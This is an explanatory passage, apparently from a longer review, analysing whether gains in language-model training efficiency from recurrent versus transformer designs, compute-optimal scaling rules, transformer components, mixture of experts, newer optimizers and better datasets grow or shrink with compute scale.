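Suppose two hypothetical designs both have a β of 0.3, but one has an α of 0.3 and the other an α of 0.2. Their compute exponents would be 0.15 and 0.12, yet a study of data scaling alone would show no difference between them. Bansal and colleagues' result is still some evidence against the view that LSTMs scale worse, because one would expect a handicap in using text to affect the data exponent too.

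The measured exponent depends heavily on the data. Gundlach and colleagues point out that Hoffmann and colleagues, using different text and a different tokenizer, got an exponent of 0.154 for transformers. That differs from the Modern transformer's 0.093 by more than the LSTM's 0.067 does. Exponents are therefore comparable only within a single study.

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of a modern recurrent network. The xLSTM is a redesigned LSTM with a larger memory, and the version in this study can process a text in parallel during training. It alternates memory layers with feedforward layers, as a transformer does with its attention layers. The team trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP per model, nearly three million times as much as the largest LSTM run of Gundlach and colleagues.

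The xLSTM reached a lower loss than a Llama 2-style transformer at every compute level tested. Their scaling exponents were nearly equal, at 0.047 for the xLSTM and 0.050 for the transformer with 22 training tokens per parameter, and 0.046 and 0.047 with 110. These values are low partly because the fits did not subtract an irreducible loss.

The xLSTM seems to lead because it needs fewer operations per token, so it can be larger for the same compute budget. When Beck and colleagues compared the best model of each type at a given budget, models of equal size had about the same loss. Their main experiments used texts of 8,192 tokens, a length at which attention takes a lot of compute. Droppo and Elibol calculate that comparing tokens takes more compute than the rest of a transformer layer once the text is longer than six times the layer's width. At 8,192 tokens, this is true of any transformer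 narrower than about 1,365. The share of compute spent comparing tokens shrinks as transformers get wider, which may be why their exponent is slightly higher.

The xLSTM has an advantage in this study, since some of the authors helped develop it and they adapted the training recipe for both networks from one for the xLSTM. But they also cite *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024), which found that other designs that avoid attention's quadratic growth in compute scale about as well as transformers.

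The table shows how much the transformer's gain over each recurrent network would grow, according to these exponents, with every tenfold increase in that network's compute.

| Study | Recurrent network | Its exponent | Transformer's exponent | Growth of the gain per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, text | One-layer LSTM | 0.067 | 0.089 (Retro) | 1.8× |
| Droppo and Elibol, speech | LSTM with residual connections | 0.167 | 0.197 | 1.4× |
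| Beck and colleagues, text | xLSTM | 0.047 | 0.050 | 1.15× |

The transformer's gain over the xLSTM starts below 1, so its growth means only that the transformer is slowly catching up. The more closely a recurrent network resembles the transformer in its other parts, the smaller the difference in slope. Reading text step by step therefore does not seem to be enough on its own to make a network's curve shallow. The evidence for a large difference in exponents concerns the plain LSTM of the 2010s, and for text it comes from a single set of small experiments.

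## Why does the division of compute between model size and data matter more at large scale?

A developer with a fixed compute budget can use it to train a larger model or to train on more text. Doubling the number of parameters at the same compute halves the number of training tokens. Loss is lowest at an intermediate model size, because a model that is too small gains little from extra text and one that is too large gets too little text to make use of its size.

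In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.73, so the number of training tokens grows as C^0.27. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues put both exponents at about 0.5. If compute grows a thousandfold, the Kaplan rule gives a model 155 times larger trained on 6.5 times as many tokens, while the Hoffmann rule makes both about 32 times larger.

According to Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer and the switch between these rules are the two large innovations whose gains grow with compute. They derived the gain from the switch using a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted, and trained no models to measure it.

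### Why Kaplan's small experiments misled

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, traced the error using more than 900 training runs on models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. When they copied Kaplan and colleagues' settings, they got an exponent for model size of 0.84 to 0.86, depending on the text. Kaplan and colleagues had measured 0.88, then adjusted it to 0.73 because their batch size (the amount of text a model processes between parameter updates) was not the most efficient.

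Part of the error came from leaving the vocabulary layers, or embeddings, out of the parameter count. Omitting the last of these layers understates compute by roughly 10 percent for the larger models but roughly 90 percent for the smallest. Including it lowered the exponent to 0.70.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) explains why leaving out embedding parameters steepens the trend. By the paper's formula, a model with 1 million parameters outside the embedding layers has 5.7 million in total, and one with 100 million has 122 million. The counted size therefore grows 100-fold while the total grows only 21-fold. Pearce and Song also trained five models with fewer than 5 million parameters each, and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

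The second problem was warmup, the period at the start of training in which the learning rate rises gradually. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens, which at small budgets was about as long as the best run or longer. Small models therefore needed extra text to get past the warmup. This inflated the best amount of text at small budgets, so that amount seemed to grow too slowly with compute, which made model size seem to grow too fast. When Porian and colleagues made warmup proportional to model size, they got an exponent of 0.60.

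Finally, batches of half a million tokens left the best small runs with only a few hundred updates. Once Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size and the optimizer for each model size, the exponent came to between 0.50 and 0.52. Hoffmann and colleagues had instead blamed a learning rate whose decay didn't match the length of each run. Correcting this lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and Porian and colleagues got their final result of 0.50 to 0.52 without that correction.

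All three problems shrink as models grow. Shortening the warmup and tuning the settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at the smallest compute budgets, but hardly at all at the largest. Kaplan and colleagues therefore fitted their rule to results that were distorted at small budgets, and developers then applied it to budgets thousands of times larger.

### How much compute the better split saves

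The derivation takes Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the loss as true, with the constants printed in their paper:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

With N in parameters and D in tokens, the Kaplan rule is

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27

Putting these into the formula gives the reducible loss under the Kaplan rule:

R = 28,738 / C^0.248 + 20.3 / C^0.0756

The best split for a given budget is the one at which a model 1 percent larger, with 1 percent less text, lowers one part of the loss as much as it raises the other. Solving for it gives a reducible loss that falls as C^−0.154. Turned around, the compute that the best split needs to reach a reducible loss of R is

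5.4 × 10¹⁹ / R^6.512

The gain is C divided by this amount.

At 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, the Kaplan rule calls for training a model with 1.2 trillion parameters on 140 billion tokens of text. The part of the loss due to limited model size is 0.032 and the part due to limited text is 0.312, so R is 0.344. The best split trains a model with 11 billion parameters on 840 billion tokens and reaches the same loss with about 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, a gain of 18×.

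| Compute (FLOP) | Kaplan rule: parameters, tokens | Best split: parameters, tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.7 million, 960 million | 10 million, 170 million | 2.6× |
| 10²⁰ | 1.4 billion, 12 billion | 640 million, 26 billion | 1.2× |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 50 billion, 43 billion | 5.8 billion, 370 billion | 3.7× |
| 10²⁴ | 1.2 trillion, 140 billion | 41 billion, 4 trillion | 18× |
| 10²⁵ | 6.4 trillion, 260 billion | 120 billion, 14 trillion | 46× |

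These gains are calculated with the compute of the run that follows the Kaplan rule held fixed. If we instead fix the compute of the run with the better split at 10²⁴ FLOP, a Kaplan run would need about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, a gain of 160×.

The gain first shrinks as compute grows because the two rules give the same model size at about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The Kaplan rule gives too small a model below that point and too large a model above it. Small departures from the best split waste little compute. At 10²⁰ FLOP the Kaplan model is 2.2 times too large, which wastes less than a fifth of the compute, but at 10²⁴ FLOP it is 29 times too large.

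Much of the gain at the small end, though, is an artifact of how parameters were counted. Gundlach and colleagues put Kaplan's parameter count, which leaves out the embeddings, into a formula meant for the full count. Pearce and Song's conversion gives the table's 1.7-million-parameter model about 7.4 million parameters with embeddings included. Correcting the model's size and compute lowers the gain from 2.6× to about 1.3×. The correction is negligible at large budgets.

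The gain grows with compute because, under the Kaplan rule, the part of the loss due to limited training text falls only as C^−0.0756. By 10²⁴ FLOP, this part makes up 91 percent of the reducible loss, so adding parameters can hardly help. In the limit of large compute, the gain grows 3.2-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues offer a simple power law for this limit and suggest using it from roughly 10²³ FLOP, but at that scale it gives a gain of 3×, compared with 7× from the full formula.

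On a chart, this looks much like the growing gap between the LSTM and the transformer, but the cause is different. The network and the exponents for size and data are the same on both curves, and the developer's choice of N and D gets worse with scale. A developer could have left the Kaplan curve at any budget by training a smaller model on more text, without inventing anything. Once a developer has found the best split, changing the split again brings no further gain at any budget, even though the measured gain over the Kaplan rule keeps rising with compute.

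### The disputed constants

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann and colleagues' more than 400 data points from a figure and found that the published constants fit them badly. One reason is that Hoffmann and colleagues rounded the exponent for data from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term of the loss by about 13 percent for a typical dataset. The other reason, which Hoffmann's team confirmed, is that their fitting program stopped too early.

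The derivation by Gundlach and colleagues uses the rounded constants. Repeating it with the unrounded ones, and with those that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, gives much smaller gains at large budgets:

| Compute under the Kaplan rule (FLOP) | Rounded constants | Unrounded constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.2× | 1.1× | 1.1× |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.7× | 3.0× | 2.3× |
| 10²⁴ | 18× | 13× | 8× |
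| 10²⁵ | 46× | 33× | 17× |

The refitted constants are more reliable because they imply about 20 tokens per parameter for a run of Chinchilla's size, which is the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used and the one their two other methods give. Their own fitted formula implies about 70 tokens per parameter.

Even the refitted values are uncertain at the high-compute end of the table. From just under 10²³ FLOP upward, the Kaplan rule gives fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. The data contain only a handful of runs with so few tokens per parameter, and Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five of them from their fit because those runs had losses up to 70 percent higher than runs with similar compute. If the formula underestimates the loss of such runs, the true gain is larger than the table shows. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which the effects of model size and data interact, and this formula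 usually predicts unseen runs better than Chinchilla's sum of separate terms.

The formula's five constants are also hard to determine from a few hundred data points. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and searched for alternative fits that match each set at least as well as the standard procedure's answer. When they extrapolated to 300 times the largest compute in each set, the alternatives' predictions of the compute needed for a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of this difference may cancel when one compares two allocations under the same formula, but nobody seems to have checked how much.

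The evidence for the Chinchilla rule itself is stronger than the evidence for the size of the gain. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, deliberately distorted the parameter counts used to derive the rule and found that its main results held despite sizable errors. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) re-extracted the data from the same figure and got an exponent of about 0.50 for model size, with an uncertainty more than forty times wider than Hoffmann and colleagues reported.

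### What developers actually did

A gain over the Kaplan rule is historical progress only if developers followed the rule. Hoffmann and colleagues list the large models of the time with their sizes and amounts of training text, and most were trained on about 300 billion tokens, regardless of size. The next table compares three of these models and Google's PaLM with the best split of compute between model size and data, using the same loss formula to calculate the gains.

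| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Gain over the Kaplan rule at this compute | Gain over the actual split | The same, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 11× | 3.0× | 1.6× |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 13× | 3.9× | 2.0× |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 17× | 6.3× | 2.9× |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 26× | 3.6× | 1.7× |

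All four developers trained on more text than the rule prescribes, so their mistake wasted several times less compute than the formula suggests. Gundlach and colleagues count the switch as nearly 10× in their total. That figure is fair for the rule as written but too high for the models people trained.

Part of the gap comes from how the rule was read. Kaplan and colleagues stated it for the least compute a run could need, which a developer approaches only with very small batches. At the batch size they recommended, a run processes about twice as much text as it would with very small batches. With this adjustment, the rule gives about 310 billion parameters and 170 billion tokens at GPT-3's compute, and the gain over it falls from 11× to about 6×.

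Ho and colleagues had earlier calculated a gain of 1.75× for models at GPT-2's scale and 4× at PaLM's. They took the lowest loss that Kaplan's formula predicts at each compute budget, then calculated how much compute Chinchilla's formula requires to reach that loss. But Kaplan and colleagues fitted their formula to different text, tokenized differently, so some of the difference between the two predictions is unrelated to how a developer divides compute. Gundlach and colleagues avoid this problem by using one formula for both allocations. Still, the 4× for PaLM happens to be close to the 3.6× that this formula gives for PaLM's actual split.

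Direct tests confirm the direction of the effect more than its size. At 10²¹ FLOP, where the derivation gives a gain of 1.8×, Hoffmann and colleagues trained one model of the size they predicted would be best and another of the size Kaplan's analysis recommended. The first was clearly better. Chinchilla then outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks with the same compute, a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. Neither comparison measured how much compute the older split would have needed to match the newer one.

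Many developers now deliberately train smaller models on more text than even the Chinchilla rule advises, because smaller models take less compute to run. By the refitted constants, a run with ten times the best number of tokens per parameter needs about 1.6 times as much compute to reach the same loss. This factor is the same at every budget, so it lowers the gain over the Kaplan rule without changing how that gain grows with scale. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the gain falls from 8× to about 5×. Such a model is less efficient if only training compute is counted, though its developer may save far more compute when running it.

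## Do the changes made to transformers since 2017 gain or lose value with scale?

Developers have changed most parts of the transformer since 2017. They have replaced the activation function in its feedforward layers (which process each token separately), its method of representing word order, and the steps that keep its internal values in a normal range. Many now split each feedforward layer into a mixture of experts, and some have replaced AdamW with a newer optimizer. Researchers can test most of these changes one at a time on a model that takes little compute to train.

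### One component at a time

An ablation is an experiment that removes or reverts one component to measure what it contributes. Gundlach and colleagues ran a series of them on a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. For each variant they tried at least three learning rates, then measured how much compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant reached. A full run took about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, some 200 million times less than GPT-3. The revised version of their paper gives these gains:

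| Newer choice | Older choice | What the component does | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | GeLU | Activation function: decides which signals pass through a feedforward layer | 1.17× |
| Rotary encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | Gives attention information about the order of tokens | 1.44× |
| Normalization before each layer | Normalization after it | Rescales the network's internal numbers | 1.87× |
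| RMSNorm | Layer normalization | A simpler rescaling that skips subtracting the average | 1.09× |
| Cosine schedule | Older schedules | Lowers the learning rate during training | under 1.05× |
| AdamW | Stochastic gradient descent | Adjusts the parameters | 1.67× |

The last row does not count as progress since 2017, because the original transformer already used Adam, and the team found a negligible difference between Adam and AdamW.

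AdamW's 1.67× gain also depends on the batch size. The team measured it with batches of 64 short sequences, about 8,000 tokens, and found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with stochastic gradient descent on more than 128 sequences at a time. AdamW's advantage is probably much larger at the batch size Kaplan and colleagues used, half a million tokens, so its gain may look constant across scales only because the experiments used small batches.

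Rotary encoding has a similar problem. It rotates each vector that attention compares by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the comparison reflects the distance between tokens. This should matter more in long texts, and the team expects the gain to vary with sequence length, but it used only 128-token sequences.

Savings in training compute don't capture the full benefit of normalizing before each layer. This placement also makes training more stable, which a developer may value more than the saved compute. If a large model that normalizes after each layer, as the older design did, fails to train at all, the compute gain at that size has no finite value.

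### Why the gains do not simply multiply

If the changes to the activation function, position encoding, normalization and schedule worked independently, their gains would multiply to make a transformer 3.55 times more efficient. Gundlach and colleagues checked this with their Retro transformer, which reverts all of these changes at once. At a loss of 5.3, the Modern transformer was only 1.33 times more efficient than the Retro one.

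They explain the shortfall with a comparison to cars. A Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts no longer suit it. Someone who swapped old parts into the modern car one at a time would therefore overestimate how much each new part had contributed. Similarly, reverting one component of a modern transformer may worsen performance by more than that component contributed to the historical improvement.

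The explanation is plausible, but the 1.33× figure exaggerates the effect. It comes from extending the fitted scaling curves well below 10¹⁶ FLOP, where their data begin. A footnote reports 2.7× from individual training curves. That figure is fairer to compare with the single ablations, and it puts the combined gain about a quarter below the product instead of more than 60 percent below.

In the paper's second example, multiplying predicts a gain of 21.7× over the LSTM, but the measured gain is 7.9×. This is the same discrepancy, since 3.55× is a factor of the 21.7×.

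The combined gain changes with scale only if the Modern and Retro transformers have different scaling exponents. Gundlach and colleagues treat the difference between the two exponents, 0.093 for the Modern transformer and 0.089 for the Retro one, as negligible. Taken literally, these exponents make the gain grow by about 10 percent with each tenfold increase in compute, so it would double between 10¹⁵ and 10²² FLOP. By the same calculation, the Retro transformer's gain over the LSTM grows by 80 percent per tenfold increase. The confidence intervals on the exponents, at most ±0.001, are narrower than the difference between the Modern and Retro exponents, but they leave out tuning errors, which could easily be as large as that difference.

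Although the curves for the whole bundle are nearly parallel, the gain from each component could still change with scale, because one gain that grows could cancel another that shrinks. The team infers that no single component changes the exponent much, but it tested only the optimizer separately at several scales.

### Two sizes of nanoGPT

Sanderson and colleagues tested components separately in two sizes of nanoGPT, a compact public implementation of OpenAI's GPT-2. One had about 50 million parameters and the other about 110 million. The researchers divided innovations into "compute-independent" ones, which should help at any scale, and "compute-dependent" ones, which should help mainly at large scale.

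They tested layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention from the first group, and multi-query attention and sparse attention from the second. FlashAttention computes ordinary attention with fewer slow transfers of data inside the chip. Attention runs several searches through the text in parallel, and multi-query attention makes these searches share some parameters, which saves memory when the finished model runs. In sparse attention, each token draws on only some of the earlier ones.

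Every model trained for 50,000 steps. The gain is the number of steps the baseline took to reach its final loss, divided by the number the changed model took to reach the same loss. If the changed model never reached that loss, the comparison uses the changed model's best loss instead.

| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84× | 1.42× |
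| Rotary encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

The paper's headline gain of up to 3.5× comes only from the smaller model. In a model twice the size, the combined gain of the supposedly compute-independent changes is only about half as large. If the gain kept falling at that pace, it would vanish at about 220 million parameters. That is hard to believe, because developers use rotary encoding and some form of normalization in far larger models.

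The design of the experiment may explain the drop. Both models trained for the same number of steps, a twelfth of what full-size nanoGPT needs to converge, so the larger model trained on less text relative to its size. The larger model is also only 2.2 times the size of the smaller one, and the published gains have no error bars.

These gains multiply almost exactly, unlike those measured by Gundlach and colleagues. Multiplying the three separate gains gives 3.65× for the smaller model and 1.92× for the larger, and the measured combined gains are only 5 or 6 percent lower. Normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention may interfere with each other less than the four changes in the Retro transformer do. Still, this result is another reason to doubt that the large shortfall behind the 1.33× is a general rule.

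The evidence for the compute-dependent group is weaker than it appears in the table. For the larger model, the paper reports a best loss of 3.542 for the baseline, 3.535 for multi-query attention and 3.418 for sparse attention. Under the paper's definition, a model that gets below the baseline's loss within 50,000 steps has a gain of at least 1, so the reported gains of 0.93 and 0.96 are inconsistent with these losses. The gain is also measured in steps, so it doesn't reflect the operations that sparse attention skips. Both methods seem to improve with model size, but these numbers are too unreliable to extrapolate from.

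The compute measure leaves out the training time that FlashAttention saves. FlashAttention doesn't reduce the number of operations, so its compute gain is about 1× by design. But its training speedup rose from 1.28× for the smaller model (106 to 83 minutes) to 1.51× for the larger one (484 to 320 minutes).

### Mixture of experts

An ordinary, or dense, transformer uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture of experts replaces a feedforward layer with many separate networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The model can then have many more parameters without doing more computation per token. Researchers disagree about whether the resulting gain stays constant, shrinks or grows with scale.

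Gundlach and colleagues did not test mixture of experts, which is hard to set up in very small models. They assumed a constant gain of 2× based on earlier comparisons, most of which found about that much or less. They acknowledge that better ways of scaling the number of experts might make the gain depend on scale, but consider these methods too recent for their study, which covers progress up to 2023.

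Sanderson and colleagues did not test mixture of experts either, and estimated its gain at 7× to 11× from the literature. The 11× is the ratio of the chip-hours reported for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, to those for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture of experts with similar ability. As the team acknowledges, the two models also differ in their chips, training data and several other innovations, so the ratio does not isolate the effect of mixture of experts. The 7× has a better basis because it comes from comparing Google's Switch Transformer with a dense model that did the same computation per token.

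*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence that the gain from mixture-of-experts models grows with scale. The team, at the Chinese technology company Ant Group, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They first found good learning rates, batch sizes and ways to divide compute between model size and training data for both dense and mixture-of-experts models, so that neither kind would suffer from settings meant for the other. They then varied the design of the experts at budgets between 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

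The design's activation ratio and granularity matter most. The activation ratio is the share of experts that each token uses. Lower ratios gave a lower loss at every budget, down to 0.8 percent, the lowest ratio tested. Granularity is how finely the design divides its experts. The best value was around 12, which makes each expert a sixth the size of one at granularity 2.

The team summarized its results in a formula:

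gain = Â^(a + d · log C + β · log G + γ · (log G)²)

Here C is training compute, G is granularity, and Â is the activation ratio with a small correction that keeps the gain bounded as the ratio approaches zero. The fitted d is −0.076, so the power becomes more negative as compute grows. Because Â is below 1, this makes the gain larger. The next table gives the gain for two designs, using base 10 for the logarithm of C and base 2 for that of G. These bases reproduce the paper's best granularity and its prediction for 10²² FLOP.

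| Training compute (FLOP) | 12.5% of experts active, granularity 2 | 3.1% active, granularity 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.6× | 2.9× |
| 10²⁰ | 2.2× | 4.6× |
| 10²² | 2.9× | 7.2× |

With the sparser design, the gain grows by about 26 percent for each tenfold increase in compute. The last row lies beyond the experiments, but Tian and colleagues tested it with two larger models, a mixture of experts with 17.5 billion parameters (0.85 billion active per token) and a dense model with 6.1 billion. After training on the same trillion tokens, the mixture of experts had a slightly lower loss, with about a seventh of the compute.

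For a design this sparse, the formula gives a gain of only about 5× at the top of the original experimental range, so the larger test suggests that the gain grows with scale. But this is a single comparison, and both models were trained on much more text than is optimal for their size under the Chinchilla rule.

*Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark and colleagues, 2022) had reached the opposite conclusion, that the advantage shrinks as models grow. But Clark and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text, 130 billion tokens, and an expert learns only from the tokens the router sends to it. With 64 experts and one in use at a time, each would receive about two billion tokens regardless of its size, so the experts in larger models would get less text per parameter.

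*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski and colleagues, 2024) increased the amount of training text along with model size and used smaller, more numerous experts. With both changes, the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense models widened with scale.

The allocation rules that Tian and colleagues fitted support the same conclusion. At every budget they tested, the best mixture of experts was smaller than the best dense model and trained on more text. By their formulas, it needs about 1.5 times as much text at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.8 times as much at 10²² FLOP. Holding the text fixed therefore puts mixture of experts at a disadvantage that grows with the budget. This probably explains much of the disagreement, though the studies also differ in routing methods and expert sizes.

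Models from different years are also harder to compare because developers have changed the design while increasing compute. The gain rises from 1.6× at the top left of the table to 7.2× at the bottom right. With the first design, the extra compute would have raised it only to 2.9×, and the rest of the increase comes from using smaller experts and activating fewer of them. A historical trend that combines changes in design and compute would make the gain look much more dependent on scale than it is for any fixed design.

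So the constant 2× is a reasonable average for designs with a few large experts, but it is too low for sparse, fine-grained designs trained with a lot of compute. Tian and colleagues' results suggest that mixture of experts is one of the scale-dependent innovations. The gain in compute overstates the practical saving, because the hardware must hold all 17.5 billion parameters in memory even though each token uses only a twentieth of them.

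### Optimizers that may lose their advantage

Muon, the best known of the matrix-based optimizers, evens out the strength of each update across directions so that a few don't dominate. The Chinese developer Moonshot used a variant to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. This shows that Muon works at that size, but doesn't establish how much compute it saves there.

Early reports put Muon's speedup over AdamW at 2×. According to Wen and colleagues, many such figures reflect a badly tuned baseline. When they took the settings from GPT-3's training recipe, which several earlier comparisons had used, and changed only the learning rate, AdamW itself became up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model.

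In the full comparison, the best speedup fell from 1.4× to 1.1× as models grew. The optimizers were tuned one setting at a time until no change improved the results. A scaling law fitted to 16 of the AdamW and Muon runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

Full tuning at 1.2 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so the team predicted the best settings from smaller models. A full search for AdamW showed that the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss, but the team reports no such check for Muon. Even a small error in Muon's settings could matter, because with a scaling exponent of 0.05, lowering its loss by only 1.2 percent would raise its speedup from 1.1× to 1.4×.

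Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, argued that wrong settings at large sizes had caused the decline. They trained models with 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using the same widths and depths as Wen and colleagues. They tuned each optimizer thoroughly on the smallest model and used scaling rules to choose its settings for the larger ones. Muon and two related optimizers, SOAP and Shampoo, kept a speedup of about 1.4× at every size.

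The first rule, called μP, derives each layer's learning rate from its dimensions, so that one training step changes the layer's output by about the same amount whatever the network's width. The second concerns weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters slightly at every step. Qiu and colleagues found that it should be inversely proportional to the network's width. When they left the settings unscaled, the speedup quickly disappeared. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW, the speedup fell below 1.1× at 1.4 billion parameters, close to what Wen and colleagues had found.

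Weight decay may well be the main cause of the disagreement. In a common version of AdamW, the learning rate multiplies the weight decay, so a learning rate that falls with width also weakens the decay. Muon's learning rate does not need to fall with width, so its decay stays too strong in wide networks unless someone lowers the decay directly. Wen and colleagues listed weight decay as a setting that needs retuning with scale for AdamW, but not for Muon.

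*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, which shares several authors with the first study, also links the shrinking gains to constant weight decay. It replaces weight decay with Hyperball, which keeps the overall size of each parameter matrix and each update fixed throughout training. Hyperball produced that study's speedup of 20 to 30 percent.

Another comparison supports the view that the gain stays constant with scale. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) fitted scaling curves for AdamW and Muon and got nearly the same exponent, about 0.05, for both. AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon to reach a loss of 2.635. The fit treats compute as a single quantity, though, and *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) objects that such fits merge the effects of model size and amount of text. Wen and colleagues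 found that the speedup falls with model size but rises with more text per parameter. If developers increase both, the two trends could cancel out and make the gain look constant.

Poor tuning can even reverse the apparent trend with scale. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) compared a variant of Muon that varies weight decay during training with ordinary constant decay. With an untuned baseline, the variant's measured advantage was about ten times too large and shrank as models grew. After tuning, the advantage was small but grew with model size. This growth was measured at only three model sizes, the largest with 94 million parameters, so it is weak evidence about large models. Still, the reversal is a reason to be cautious about any trend based on comparisons that were not carefully tuned at every size.

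Theory does not settle the question either. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) simulates a simple regression problem whose data contain a few strong patterns and many weak ones. Plain gradient descent learns the strong patterns first and may never learn the weak ones, while a method like Muon learns them all at more similar speeds. With simplified stand-ins for both optimizers, the exponent for model size was 0.31 for Muon and 0.16 for AdamW.

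If language models behaved like this, Muon's gain would grow very quickly with size, but no experiment on language models has found that. The simulated network trains only its last layer, so the simulation leaves out most of what a transformer learns. Ramani and Jain note that their framework cannot explain why the gain would shrink.

All the language-model comparisons with measured speedups stop at about 1.5 billion parameters. In image generation, *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that Muon kept its advantage per training step from 1.3 billion to 15 billion parameters, but each step took longer, which canceled some or all of the time saved. Qiu and colleagues left the optimizer's own operations out of their compute count, arguing that good engineering can make the extra time small.

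Muon's gain also depends on which loss one measures. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, compared models after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular tasks. The models trained with AdamW did better once pretraining had used enough text. Larger models reached this point with fewer tokens per parameter. Muon could therefore keep a constant gain in pretraining and still produce a worse model after fine-tuning.

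## Do gains from better data and reinforcement learning depend on scale?

The comparisons of networks and optimizers mostly kept the training text the same, but developers have also changed the text. They now add long stages of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. The gains from new text and reinforcement learning may depend on scale, though for different reasons than the gain from a new network design.

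### Seven years of recipes and datasets

In September 2026, two researchers published an experiment that separates progress in data from progress in models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe (a network design with its optimizer and training settings) and one public dataset. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest dataset is OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The latest is UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection whose makers used a trained classifier to pick useful pages.

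The researchers trained models from scratch at five budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they tried several model sizes and kept the one with the lowest loss on unseen text from the same dataset.

They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They could not compare the models by loss because the models were trained on different datasets, and any test text favors the model whose training data resembles it most. Benchmark scores are noisier than loss, so they repeated each run on the scaling curves at least three times with different random seeds.

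The table shows the gains at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The total for both changes and the doubling times are calculated from the yearly rates.

| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 12.0× | 1.51× | 20 months |
| Model recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× | 39 months |
| Both | about 15× | 1.57× | 18 months |

The researchers describe gains from the recipe and gains from the dataset as mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset once each, at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The sum of one effect for the recipe and one for the dataset explained 88 percent of the variance in scores.

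But the compute gains do not multiply. The product of the separate gains is 44×, about three times the joint gain. Once the dataset has been changed, the new recipe seems to add only about 1.25×. One possible reason is that the recipe's gain grows with scale. The joint comparison holds the 2019 combination's compute fixed, so it tests the new recipe at less than 10¹⁸ FLOP. The improvements could also overlap, or the noise could be larger than it appears.

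The 12× figure is also specific to these benchmarks. The Pile dataset did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because little of the material in its 22 sources, which include patents and parliamentary proceedings, helps with everyday multiple-choice questions. A coding benchmark might rank the datasets quite differently.

The researchers expect better data to matter less for larger models. A small model has little capacity, so learning from poor text leaves less room for learning from good text, while a large model may be able to learn from both. They also think their small training runs understate progress in models, since many innovations mainly keep very large runs stable.

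Another reason not to extrapolate the 12× figure is that the experiment measured the value of good text when it was plentiful. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP trains a 290-million-parameter model on 5.8 billion tokens, which is less than one pass through even OpenWebText.

### When clean text runs out

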